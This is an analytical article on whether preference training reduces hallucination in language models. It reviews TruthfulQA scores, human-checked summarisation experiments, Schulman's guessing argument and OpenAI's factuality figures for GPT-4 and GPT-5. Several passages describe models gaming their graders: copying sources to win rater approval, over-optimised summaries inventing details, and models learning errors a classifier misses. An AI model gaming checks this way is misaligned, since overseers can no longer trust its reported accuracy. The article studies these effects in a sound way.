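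The January scores are hard to reconcile with this table. Averaged over the three sizes with the ordinary prompt, the judges' scores were 21.0% for GPT-3, 26.4% for SFT and 47.9% for InstructGPT, which puts SFT slightly ahead of GPT-3, whereas in January it was slightly behind. The January score for SFT (0.206) equals that of the largest SFT model with the cautious prompt, but the scores for the other two models do not match. OpenAI may have used different prompts or a different version of the models. Either way, the demonstrations changed the share of truthful and informative answers by only a few points, and nearly all of the large gain in the judges' scores came from reinforcement learning.

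Ouyang and colleagues report that, when given the cautious prompt, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to be truthful and uninformative instead of confidently stating a falsehood, and that GPT-3 was worse at this. Human graders agreed with the judges in this respect. RLHF therefore seems to have improved the models' ability to hold back when told to, which is a different benefit from knowing more true answers.

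### Before-and-after results for other models

Other papers report TruthfulQA scores before and after preference training. Four of the best known are *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, Anthropic), *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI), *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, Meta) and *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024). People did not grade the answers in any of them.

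| Work | Format | What produced the score | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Multiple choice | Answer probabilities | Higher for large models |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Multiple choice | Program checking the chosen answer | Much higher |
| Touvron and colleagues | Written answers | Judge models | 50.2% to 64.1% (largest model) |
| Li and colleagues | Multiple choice | Program checking the chosen answer | About 25% lower |

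Anthropic's model was still far from reliable after its gain, scoring about 31% on the version where guessing gets 22.6%. An earlier Anthropic model had already improved its score without preference training. Evans and colleagues report that the plain 52-billion-parameter model followed the usual pattern, in which larger models score worse. The pattern reversed at large sizes once Anthropic had trained the model to behave as though it always had a long prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

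OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved a lot after RLHF. This is probably the strongest of the positive results, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for caveats or length. But the improvement could have come from demonstrations as well as from reinforcement learning. The report also compares a base model, which has to be shown the format of the test, with one trained to answer questions.

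For Llama 2, Meta used the same kind of judge models that had overrated InstructGPT, more than a year after Evans and colleagues recommended checking them against human grades. The chat models write longer and more cautious answers than the base models, so some of the 14-point gain may come from style. Only a large bias could explain the whole gain, however, and the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained even more (33.3% to 57.0%). The comparison is again between the base model and the finished chat model, so it measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF.

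Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju got the opposite result. They trained four small open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 25% lower after training. Most of the fall happened during SFT, before the models had learned anything from comparisons, so reinforcement learning did not cause most of it.

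Differences in models and data could explain why this study found the opposite of the other three, without any disagreement about what RLHF does in general. Its models were much smaller, and the smallest InstructGPT also did slightly worse than its base model when people graded it. Its fine-tuning data came from conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply, and nobody had checked the facts in them. A large company's private data may be more carefully fact-checked.

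### How the format and the grader can reverse a result

The largest SFT model with the cautious prompt gave truthful answers 85.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for GPT-3, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 24.2% to 20.6%. A developer could accurately report either that training nearly doubled truthfulness or that it made the model less useful as a source of true information.

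This can happen with reinforcement learning too. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the cautious instruction without example questions, the 6-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone was truthful 92.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for GPT-3. But only 18.7% of its answers were both truthful and informative, slightly below GPT-3's 21.2%.

People and the judge models disagreed on whether the smallest InstructGPT did better than GPT-3. With the ordinary prompt, the judge models rated 28.5% of InstructGPT's answers truthful and informative, compared with 19.3% of GPT-3's, while people rated InstructGPT slightly worse. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the informativeness judge, because InstructGPT scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on the automatic measure of truthfulness alone, at 29.7% against 31.2%.

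Switching from written answers to multiple choice can have a similar effect. To see why, suppose that a question about cracking your knuckles has two reference answers, "Nothing in particular happens" and "You may develop arthritis".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | "You may develop arthritis" | "Studies have found no link with arthritis" |
| Probability of the true reference answer | 2% | 0.1% |
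| Probability of the false reference answer | 3% | 0.2% |
| Multiple-choice score | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 33% |

The model's written answer has changed from false to true, but its score has fallen. The model is now unlikely to write either reference answer, so the score depends on the ratio between two very small probabilities. Fine-tuning greatly changes a model's style and may not lower both probabilities by the same factor.

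Multiple choice also removes the option of declining. A model that has learned to output "I have no comment" when its uncertainty is high is scored as truthful when it writes its own answers, but the multiple-choice version scores the probabilities it assigns to the listed answers, even if it would have written none of them. Written answers are closer to what users get in this respect.

InstructGPT illustrates the gap between written and multiple-choice results. The judges rated 68.9% of its largest version's written answers both truthful and informative. On multiple choice, Evans and colleagues found that its score rose so slowly with size that, if the trend continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would reach only 48%, compared with about 95% for humans. They expected real models to improve faster, and the written and multiple-choice percentages are on different scales.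 Even so, the multiple-choice results alone would not have suggested that InstructGPT was a major advance in truthfulness.

Human grades of written answers are the best evidence of whether a chatbot tells its users fewer falsehoods, provided that the results include grades for both truthfulness and informativeness. These grades indicate that RLHF modestly improved the larger InstructGPT models. GPT-4's multiple-choice result suggests that the improvement can be much greater in a stronger model, though that test has the model choose between given answers rather than write its own.

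### Flaws in the question set and its use today

GPT-3 is an unfair baseline because some of the questions were selected against it. Lin and colleagues published average truth scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, so the average for the filtered ones can be calculated. GPT-3 scored 0.28 on the unfiltered questions and only about 0.14 on the filtered ones. GPT-J, the largest model from another family, scored 0.29 and about 0.24. Since the filtering hurt GPT-3 much more, a new model could beat it partly by making different mistakes. InstructGPT kept most of its gain on the unfiltered questions, so the filtering was not the main source of its improvement.

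Some of the reference answers are also open to dispute. An outside researcher who compared a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 questions disagreed with the official choice on 7 of them. Another researcher, who had internet access, answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. Lin and colleagues suspected that the two researchers had made some mistakes, perhaps because of limited time. Disagreement on this scale hardly mattered when GPT-3 scored 20%, but it makes small differences between models that score above 90% hard to interpret.

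TruthfulQA covers only a narrow part of hallucination. Its questions are short and about general knowledge, and most test whether a model repeats a well-known myth. A model could learn to reject all these myths and still invent a court case or the title of a scientific paper. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, and they did not test long articles or extended conversations. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so recent models may have been trained on them.

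In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) acknowledged another problem with the multiple-choice version, which Alex Turner had analysed. A model might find the true answer by picking the odd one out, without knowing anything about the subject, and this could inflate scores. They released a new version with only two options per question, which removes that shortcut. Nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with several, which suggests that the extra options had not helped the models much and that the flaw may have had little effect on published scores.

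*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance on the two-option version. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the test has little room left to distinguish between them.

Researchers still use TruthfulQA for smaller models and for comparing techniques. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists scores for 17 models. Open models from Microsoft and IBM hold the top three places, and the highest score is 77.5%. Wizwand's *Question Answering on TruthfulQA (Accuracy)*, which collects published results, has entries from February 2026 comparing prompting methods on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3. The scores ranged from about 49% to 53%. With 817 questions, a difference of that size between two methods could easily be due to chance.

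## Human fact checks in controlled training experiments

InstructGPT is hard to compare with its SFT baseline because reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model. Several research teams avoided this problem in smaller experiments by comparing each trained model with the exact version it had started from, and people checked the facts. The models worked from a supplied text, so the results concern closed-domain hallucination. Training against a reward usually reduced unsupported statements, but sometimes this was mostly because the model copied its source.

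### Accuracy through copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write short summaries of Reddit posts and of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each Reddit post came with a summary by the person who wrote it (a "TL;DR"), and the articles came with the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published. Raters working for Scale AI saw four summaries of the same text and picked the best. The main models learned from 60,000 of these choices. Raters made the choices during training, so they kept seeing summaries from recent versions of the model.

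The team ran reinforcement learning from both the base model and an SFT model that had learned to imitate the human-written summaries. The researchers themselves read summaries of 30 texts from each collection and counted how many made only statements that the source supported. The table also gives the share of sentences that each model copied whole, based on figures in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same experiment.

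| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4% | 8% |
| Base model, then reinforcement learning | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 71% | 98% |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 3% | 16% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 6% | 30% |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of accurate summaries from 12 of 60 to 55 of 60 when it started from the base model, and from 27 to 31 when it started from the SFT model. If every summary counts as an independent case, the second difference is about seven percentage points with a standard error of about nine, so it could easily be chance.

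Copying explains most of the contrast, because a sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The SFT models paraphrased badly, often swapping people's names or joining parts of different sentences into a false one. Scale's raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but none to penalise copying. The base model occasionally copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying.

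It is less clear that the raters were rewarding accuracy. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The OpenAI researchers disagreed, because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the main message. They thought the raters wanted to work fast and had adopted the rule of thumb "if the summary copies, then select it". If so, the reward model learned to score copying highly, and accuracy was a by-product. The same rule would not improve accuracy on questions without a source text to copy.

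### Accuracy on a scale of its own

Much of the same team tried again the following year with better-supervised raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and collected almost 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They paid about 80 contractors by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing, and dismissed the worst performers. Before reading a post, each rater wrote down what they understood from the summaries alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

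For the final evaluation, raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for accuracy, and separately for coverage, coherence and overall quality. The accuracy scale was strict:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | No incorrect statements or misleading implications |
| 5 | Something, however small, that the post does not mention or that contradicts it |
| 4 | At least one substantial addition or contradiction |
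| 1 | Completely wrong or made up |

Unlike InstructGPT's yes/no label, this scale separates a trivial slip from an invented summary.

The RLHF models beat the SFT models on all four scales, most clearly on coverage. Stiennon and colleagues show the accuracy scores only in a chart, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. Summaries from the larger RLHF model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, that the RLHF models could still write inaccurate summaries.

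The larger model became more accurate while copying less from the source. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the source. From SFT to RLHF, this overlap fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model but rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one. The RLHF models also had more opportunities to make errors, because raters tended to like longer summaries and the models drifted towards the maximum length.

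The reward model had apparently learned to recognise at least one kind of factual error. When the researchers reversed who did what to whom in human-written summaries, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Swapped names were a typical fault of the 2019 SFT models, so a reward model that penalises them could plausibly improve accuracy without copying.

Raters were still weighing accuracy against other qualities. Their instructions for comparing summaries ranked accuracy third in importance, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one case, a woman had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law.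 Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example from ten disputed comparisons because it illustrated the trade-off, so it is weak evidence of how often raters preferred inaccurate summaries.

Too much training against the reward model also made the summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, which let them move further from the SFT model to raise the reward. Raters liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. In one example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old man had written a post asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The heavily optimised summary said he was putting off the hobby for "logistics reasons", which appear nowhere in his post. So the effect of RLHF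 on fabrication depends partly on how far the developer trains against the reward model.

### A reward for staying within the source

In both summarisation studies, raters judged overall quality during training, and accuracy was only one part of it. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded the model only for consistency with the source. The reward came from a classifier, so this is not RLHF, but people checked the results.

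The classifier had learned textual entailment, which means judging whether one text follows from another. After the model finished a summary, the classifier estimated the probability that the summary followed from the article, and the reward was:

(1 − *α*) · log(probability of entailment) + *α* · log(*π*_SFT / *π*_RL)

The second term is the KL penalty. Roit and colleagues compared a weak penalty (*α* = 0.1) with a stronger one (*α* = 0.2). They also sampled words more freely in the weak-penalty version, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

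They chose XSum, a collection of BBC articles, because it makes fabrication likely. Each article's opening sentence serves as the reference summary, and the remaining text is the source. Opening sentences often contain names or numbers that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add details that aren't in the source.

Three people rated each summary of 100 test articles. They answered yes or no to whether the article supported the summary, and quoted any unsupported phrase. They were told to answer no for even a slight deviation. The classifier's percentages below cover the whole test set. All the models have 11 billion parameters.

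| Summary written by | Supported, according to people | Supported, according to the classifier | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (reference) | 23.6% | not reported | not reported |
| SFT | 27.3% | 63.9% | 21.7 |
| SFT on references that passed the classifier | 31.3% | 74.5% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 39.0% | 83.2% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 56.6% | 94.7% | 17.7 |

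The share of supported summaries was twice as high for the best model trained with reinforcement learning as for the SFT model. The three ratings of each summary are not independent, but the difference is more than four standard errors even if each article counts only once. This is the clearest human-checked evidence in these experiments that reinforcement learning can make a model fabricate less than the SFT model it started from.

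The classifier flagged unsupported content in only about 5% of the best model's summaries, while people found a problem in 43%. The model had been trained to satisfy that classifier, so it had presumably learned to make the kinds of errors the classifier misses. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that a majority of raters had rejected and found that 28 had a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. The classifier had passed most of these. They suspected the classifier sometimes relied on knowledge from its own training instead of on the article.

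The researchers followed the stronger-penalty model through training and picked 60 cases in which the classifier's label flipped, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something more general. For example, two astronauts who "landed in Florida" in an early summary "returned to Earth" in a later one. In another 16, the main claim had changed. The best model's summaries were 18% shorter than the SFT model's, but raters judged that 78.0% of them covered the important information, compared with 61.6% for SFT. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, reached a degenerate solution in which its summaries were half as long as the references.

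Roit and colleagues also ran their classifier on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had released. It rated 94.6% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model as fully supported, compared with 94.1% from Roit's own SFT model and 99.4% from Roit's model trained with the entailment reward. Ordinary RLHF seems to bring no gain over SFT here, although Stiennon's raters had found one. The raters' result deserves more weight, because no person checked the classifier's comparison and it used a different SFT model. The RLHF summaries were also about a third longer, so an equal share of fully supported summaries probably means fewer unsupported claims per sentence.

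### Errors marked sentence by sentence

Ordinary RLHF trains a model on human judgments of which whole answer is better. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether it helps to use feedback on which part of an answer is wrong. In their experiment, people also compared SFT directly with ordinary RLHF, counting factual errors separately from other faults.

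The task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in a few sentences, using Wikipedia passages supplied with it. The researchers produced the SFT model by training T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test then gave two kinds of feedback on the SFT model's answers to about 2,850 further training questions.

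For the preference version, workers saw four answers to each question and compared them in pairs, considering every error they could find. For the fine-grained version, they highlighted the errors in one answer and sorted them into three groups:

- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support
- information missing from the answer as a whole

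Either kind of feedback took about six minutes per question, while writing a full answer took about 15.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each group of errors. The factuality model gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and training multiplies this by a weight of 0.5. An answer with two correct sentences and one false one therefore earns 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5 for factuality. The language model receives the penalty at the end of the false sentence, which makes it much clearer what to change than a single score for the whole answer would. The relevance model works the same way on smaller pieces of text, with a weight of 0.3, and the completeness model scores the whole answer.

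The same workers then marked errors in 200 test answers from each model. Both RLHF models made far fewer factual errors than the SFT model they started from, but preference RLHF produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than SFT. Fine-grained RLHF made fewer errors of both kinds than preference RLHF. It also made fewer factual errors than a model trained by SFT on all 3,853 human-written answers, almost four times as many as the starting SFT model was trained on.

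The paper shows the human error rates only in a chart. It does print scores from the reward models, which people did not check. They point in the same direction:

| Model | Sentences predicted free of factual error | Text predicted relevant and not repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1,000 answers | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| SFT, 3,853 answers | 75.6% | 50.8% |
| Preference RLHF | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 81.6% | 51.3% |

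The factuality score probably overstates the accuracy of fine-grained RLHF, which was trained on the reward model that produces the score. Preference RLHF was not trained on that model, so its rise of about three points doesn't have this bias. However, the reward model was right about only 78% of sentences, and a small change in its mistakes could produce a difference of this size. The human labels are better evidence. In a check on 300 training examples, two workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

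The human result for preference RLHF is less certain because of how workers marked errors. They didn't check text for factual errors once they had marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and Wu and colleagues left such text out of the factual error rate. Preference RLHF produced more off-topic text than SFT, so its factual error rate may omit more false statements.

Copying may account for some of the improvement here too. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers to the question, not background information. A model can therefore lower its error rate per sentence by adding background from the passages, even if its answer to the question is still wrong. An answer with one false sentence and two accurate ones copied from Wikipedia has an error rate of a third. With four copied sentences, the rate falls to a fifth.

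In the fine-grained models, halving the reward weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers nearly 50% longer. The share of sentences predicted free of factual error rose from 76% to 86%, while predicted relevance fell from 64% to 43%. Even with the standard weights, the model tended to recite background facts. Asked when the Rams, an American football team, moved to St Louis, it described the team's founding in 1936 and a move to Los Angeles before answering. Preference RLHF also led to fewer factual errors and more irrelevance, so I suspect that it too taught the model to pad its answers with safe material.

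It is less obvious what the preference reward model learned from the workers' comparisons. It predicted which of two answers they would choose only 57% of the time, not much better than chance, yet training against it still reduced factual errors. Perhaps answers that kept close to the passages won slightly more often, and reinforcement learning amplified that small advantage.

### Does imitation teach a model to guess?

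In all these experiments, reinforcement learning did at least as well as SFT on accuracy. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on InstructGPT, proposed a reason in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that if a demonstration answers a question correctly and the base model has already learned the answer, SFT teaches it to report what it has learned. If the model hasn't learned the answer, the same training makes it more likely to guess confidently. A demonstration with the answer "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold information if it has in fact learned the answer.

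People who write demonstrations can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. A careful expert who writes only true answers may cause the model to guess more than a less knowledgeable writer would. OpenAI had earlier made a simpler version of the point in its summarisation announcement, warning that a model trained to predict what a person would say "might make up facts when it is unsure".

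Reinforcement learning could correct the problem because it trains the model on its own answers, but only if the reward penalizes wrong answers. The model can then learn to answer when its internal signs of confidence are strong and to decline when they are weak, without anyone labelling which facts it has learned.

A small extension of the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues shows how much depends on raters catching them. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Raters catch a false answer with probability *q* and give it −*k*, but a false answer that they miss earns 1, as if it were correct. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect the following reward from answering:

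1 − (1 − *c*) · *q* · (1 + *k*)

This is positive when *c* is greater than 1 − 1/[*q*(1 + *k*)]. With a penalty of 3 and raters who catch every false answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If raters catch half of the false answers, the threshold drops to 50%. If they catch a quarter or fewer, the model always does better by guessing, and reinforcement learning will train it to guess, as SFT might. In this simple model, a harsher penalty can compensate for missed errors unless raters catch none.

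The XSum experiment is a fairly good test of the idea, with the article standing in for the model's knowledge. The reference summaries contain facts that the model cannot get from the article, and people found only 23.6% of the summaries fully supported. After SFT on those references, 27.3% of the model's summaries were supported. The model had learned to add unsupported details about as often as the BBC journalists who wrote the references, but unlike the model, the journalists knew their additions were true. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for unsupported statements then removed much of this tendency.

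Better demonstrations might have achieved the same thing without reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues ran a weak test of this by training an SFT model only on references that the classifier accepted, and it reached just 31.3%. The classifier accepted 60% of the training references. If people would have found 23.6% of the full training set supported, as they did in the test set, then at most 39% of the accepted references were supported (23.6 ÷ 60), and the filtered model was still learning mostly from summaries with unsupported details. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning used an imperfect classifier much more effectively than filtering did, but it doesn't show how well SFT would do on clean data.

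InstructGPT's SFT model made up information in only about 8% of its answers on tasks with a source text. This is consistent with Schulman's explanation, because those tasks supplied the facts. A contractor who summarises a document for a demonstration can take everything from the document, and the model can see the same document, so imitation teaches it to use the text it is given. The explanation predicts made-up information when the demonstration contains facts that are neither in the prompt nor in the model's memory. This is often the case for questions that a model must answer from memory, and it is the case for XSum because of how its references were produced, but it isn't for most ordinary summarisation tasks.

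The GPT-2 results also limit the claim, because SFT raised the number of accurate summaries from 12 of 60 for the base model to 27 of 60. Schulman's argument is compatible with SFT reducing fabrication overall, since the benefit of learning to do the task at all can outweigh the harm from some learned guessing.

### Automatic checks on facts from memory

A direct test of Schulman's explanation would use questions without a source text and compare training on demonstrations whose facts the base model knew with training on ones whose facts it didn't. People would then check the answers. Checking a single machine-written biography by hand takes about nine minutes, and preference training may need thousands of comparisons, so researchers who train models specifically for factual accuracy have mostly automated the checking.

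One approach builds the preference pairs automatically. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and software scores their claims, either by checking them against a reference text or by measuring how confident the model is in each one. The higher-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. Training on these pairs has substantially reduced factual errors in long answers. The confidence-based version is especially relevant to Schulman's explanation because it gives the model no outside facts, so any improvement must come from making better use of what the model already knows or from leaving out what it is unsure of.

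*On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback* (2024) combines this automation with a reward for separate parts of an answer, as in Wu's experiment. The model writes an answer, and a language model splits it into single factual statements and judges whether each one is true and helpful. The method then assigns each verdict to the words that made the statement, so reinforcement learning can penalise those specific words. Because the model trains on its own current answers, it can explore the limits of its knowledge, a condition Schulman thought imitation could not meet.

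These methods suggest that a reward aimed at facts can reduce errors that remain after SFT. They provide much less evidence about ordinary RLHF, whose raters may never check a claim. Automatic checks can also overstate the benefit, particularly if the same checker, or a similar one, supplies both the reward and the final score. On XSum, where people and a classifier judged the same models, the gain from SFT to the best model was 29 percentage points by human ratings and 31 by the classifier, but the classifier greatly underestimated how many errors remained.

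## Factuality claims in release reports, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

The controlled experiments compared each trained model with the version it started from. Developers seldom publish that comparison for the models they sell. A release report usually compares a new model with the one it replaces. Both have normally been through RLHF, and they differ in pretraining, tools and reasoning as well as in their training on human preferences. These reports can show whether ChatGPT's users now get fewer false statements, but not how much of the change comes from RLHF.

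The reports also show OpenAI relying less on human raters. In 2022, contractors marked InstructGPT's made-up details by hand. In OpenAI's main test of GPT-5 in 2025, a language model looked for errors and people checked its results. OpenAI's 2026 reports rely mostly on conversations in which users had complained about an error, and give less detail about the grading.

### GPT-4 and a reward model trained against hallucination

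According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations in internal tests, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. For the open-domain figure, OpenAI designed difficult questions in nine categories, including history, science and code, and counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with a person's ideal answer. OpenAI did not say whether people or a model judged agreement, or how often each model declined to answer.

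The GPT-3.5 models in this comparison were versions of ChatGPT that had already been through RLHF, so the 19-point difference combines the effects of a stronger base model and better fine-tuning in unknown proportions. In a separate blind test by OpenAI, human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. However, the raters were choosing the answer the user would have wanted, so the test did not directly measure factual accuracy.

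The report is more informative about how OpenAI changed the reward. For open-domain errors, it collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as not factual, gathered extra labelled comparisons, and added them to the reward model's training data. For closed-domain errors, GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer, and lists any hallucinations.
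3. If it finds some, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer. If it finds no hallucinations, the old and new answers become a comparison, with the new one preferred. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

Part of the "human feedback" thus came from a model. This method works best for closed-domain errors because the checker can compare the answer with the source text, but it can't train the reward model on errors that GPT-4 doesn't detect. The classifier in the XSum experiment had the same limit. Deleting a detail is also an easy way to pass the check, so some of these pairs may have trained the reward model to favour vaguer answers.

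OpenAI credited its measures against hallucination with raising accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. Apart from the TruthfulQA scores for the base model, this is the report's closest result to a before-and-after comparison of the training itself.

### GPT-5 and a judge model with web access

In August 2025, OpenAI released two main models under the name GPT-5. The faster one, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking replaced o3 and, like o3, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it trained both models partly to reduce factual hallucinations, both when they search the web and when they answer from memory.

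The main test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A judge model with its own web access extracted the factual claims from each response and marked minor and major errors. OpenAI published the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row is derived from them.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
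| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Wrong claims per response (calculated) | 1.01 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.34 |

If a share *e* of all claims is wrong, a response with *C* correct claims has *C* · *e*/(1−*e*) wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the averages give 6.8 × 0.129 ÷ 0.871, or about 1.01 wrong claims per response. This result is exact if OpenAI pooled all the claims before calculating the percentage, but approximate if it calculated a percentage for each response and then averaged them.

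Errors fell far more than correct claims did. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response and 6% fewer correct ones. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made about 38% fewer wrong claims and 13% fewer correct ones. Writing less at the same accuracy would have reduced both kinds of claim by the same proportion.

Writing less still helped, especially for gpt-5-main, whose responses had about 6.5 claims in total compared with GPT-4o's 7.8. If GPT-4o had made only 6.5 claims per response and kept its error rate of 12.9%, it would have made about 0.84 wrong claims instead of 1.01. By that reckoning, a little over two-fifths of gpt-5-main's improvement in wrong claims per response came from making fewer claims. The same calculation gives about a fifth for gpt-5-thinking. (The shares are smaller if the error rate falls first and the number of claims second, so these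 are upper estimates.)

The size of a reported improvement depends heavily on the measure, so a company that publishes only one percentage can choose the most flattering. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of claims that were wrong fell by 26%, wrong claims per response by 38%, and responses with a major error by 44%, all measured on the same answers to the same prompts. The corresponding reductions for gpt-5-thinking were 65%, 70% and 78%.

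### How far to trust the judge

OpenAI checked the judge by having people independently assess claims the judge had extracted. The people and the judge agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the judge "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans" and took this as a reason to trust the judge over the people.

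This is plausible because checking dates and dosages is tedious, and people can miss errors when they get bored, which isn't a problem for a model with a search tool. If it is right, people probably missed many of the false claims in earlier studies too, so this judge's rates shouldn't be compared directly with those from human raters. However, OpenAI did not report how many claims people assessed, whether they could search the web, or whether the person reviewing the disagreements knew which verdict was the judge's. A reviewer who sees the judge's explanation and a link next to a person's bare "correct" could easily be swayed toward the judge's verdict.

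The 75% agreement is also lower than an ordinary sample of claims would probably produce. The judge marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. If people marked no more than that, as OpenAI's conclusion suggests, they and the judge could disagree on at most about 26% of claims, and would reach 25% only by flagging almost entirely different ones. The claims people assessed more likely included an unusually large share of errors or borderline cases, so the 25% disagreement can't be used as a margin of error for the rates in the table.

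As with the TruthfulQA judges, the main danger is that the judge might grade one model more leniently than another. GPT-5 could have learned to satisfy the judge, as the best XSum model did with its classifier, if OpenAI trained it on rewards from a similar judge. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did, but it did use automatic scores as a reward when training GPT-5 against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

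OpenAI also tested long answers on public prompts from two benchmarks. LongFact prompts call for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular people, places and other objects, while FActScore prompts call for biographies. To grade the answers, o3 listed the claims in each one, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. By this count, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models being tested could browse.

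So o3 was grading both its own answers and those of its replacement. A judge is likely to miss a model's errors if it would make the same ones, which would have favored o3 and made the gap look smaller than it was. Web access should limit this bias, because the judge can look up claims.

### What changed besides the reward

Better search cannot fully explain gpt-5-thinking's lead, because the model kept it with browsing turned off. Without web access, it answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and o3 answered 54%, so it did not recall many more facts of that kind. It seems to have become better at leaving out claims it would have got wrong.

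If Schulman's argument is right, reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors should produce this result, but the comparison can't confirm it. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Much of that training may use rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a calculation came out right. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the reward came from people's preferences, and it published no results for GPT-5 before and after any one training stage.

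OpenAI updates its models after release, and its comparison figures for older models come from the latest version available at the time. The GPT-4o in the table is therefore the version ChatGPT users had in the summer of 2025, after more than a year of further training.

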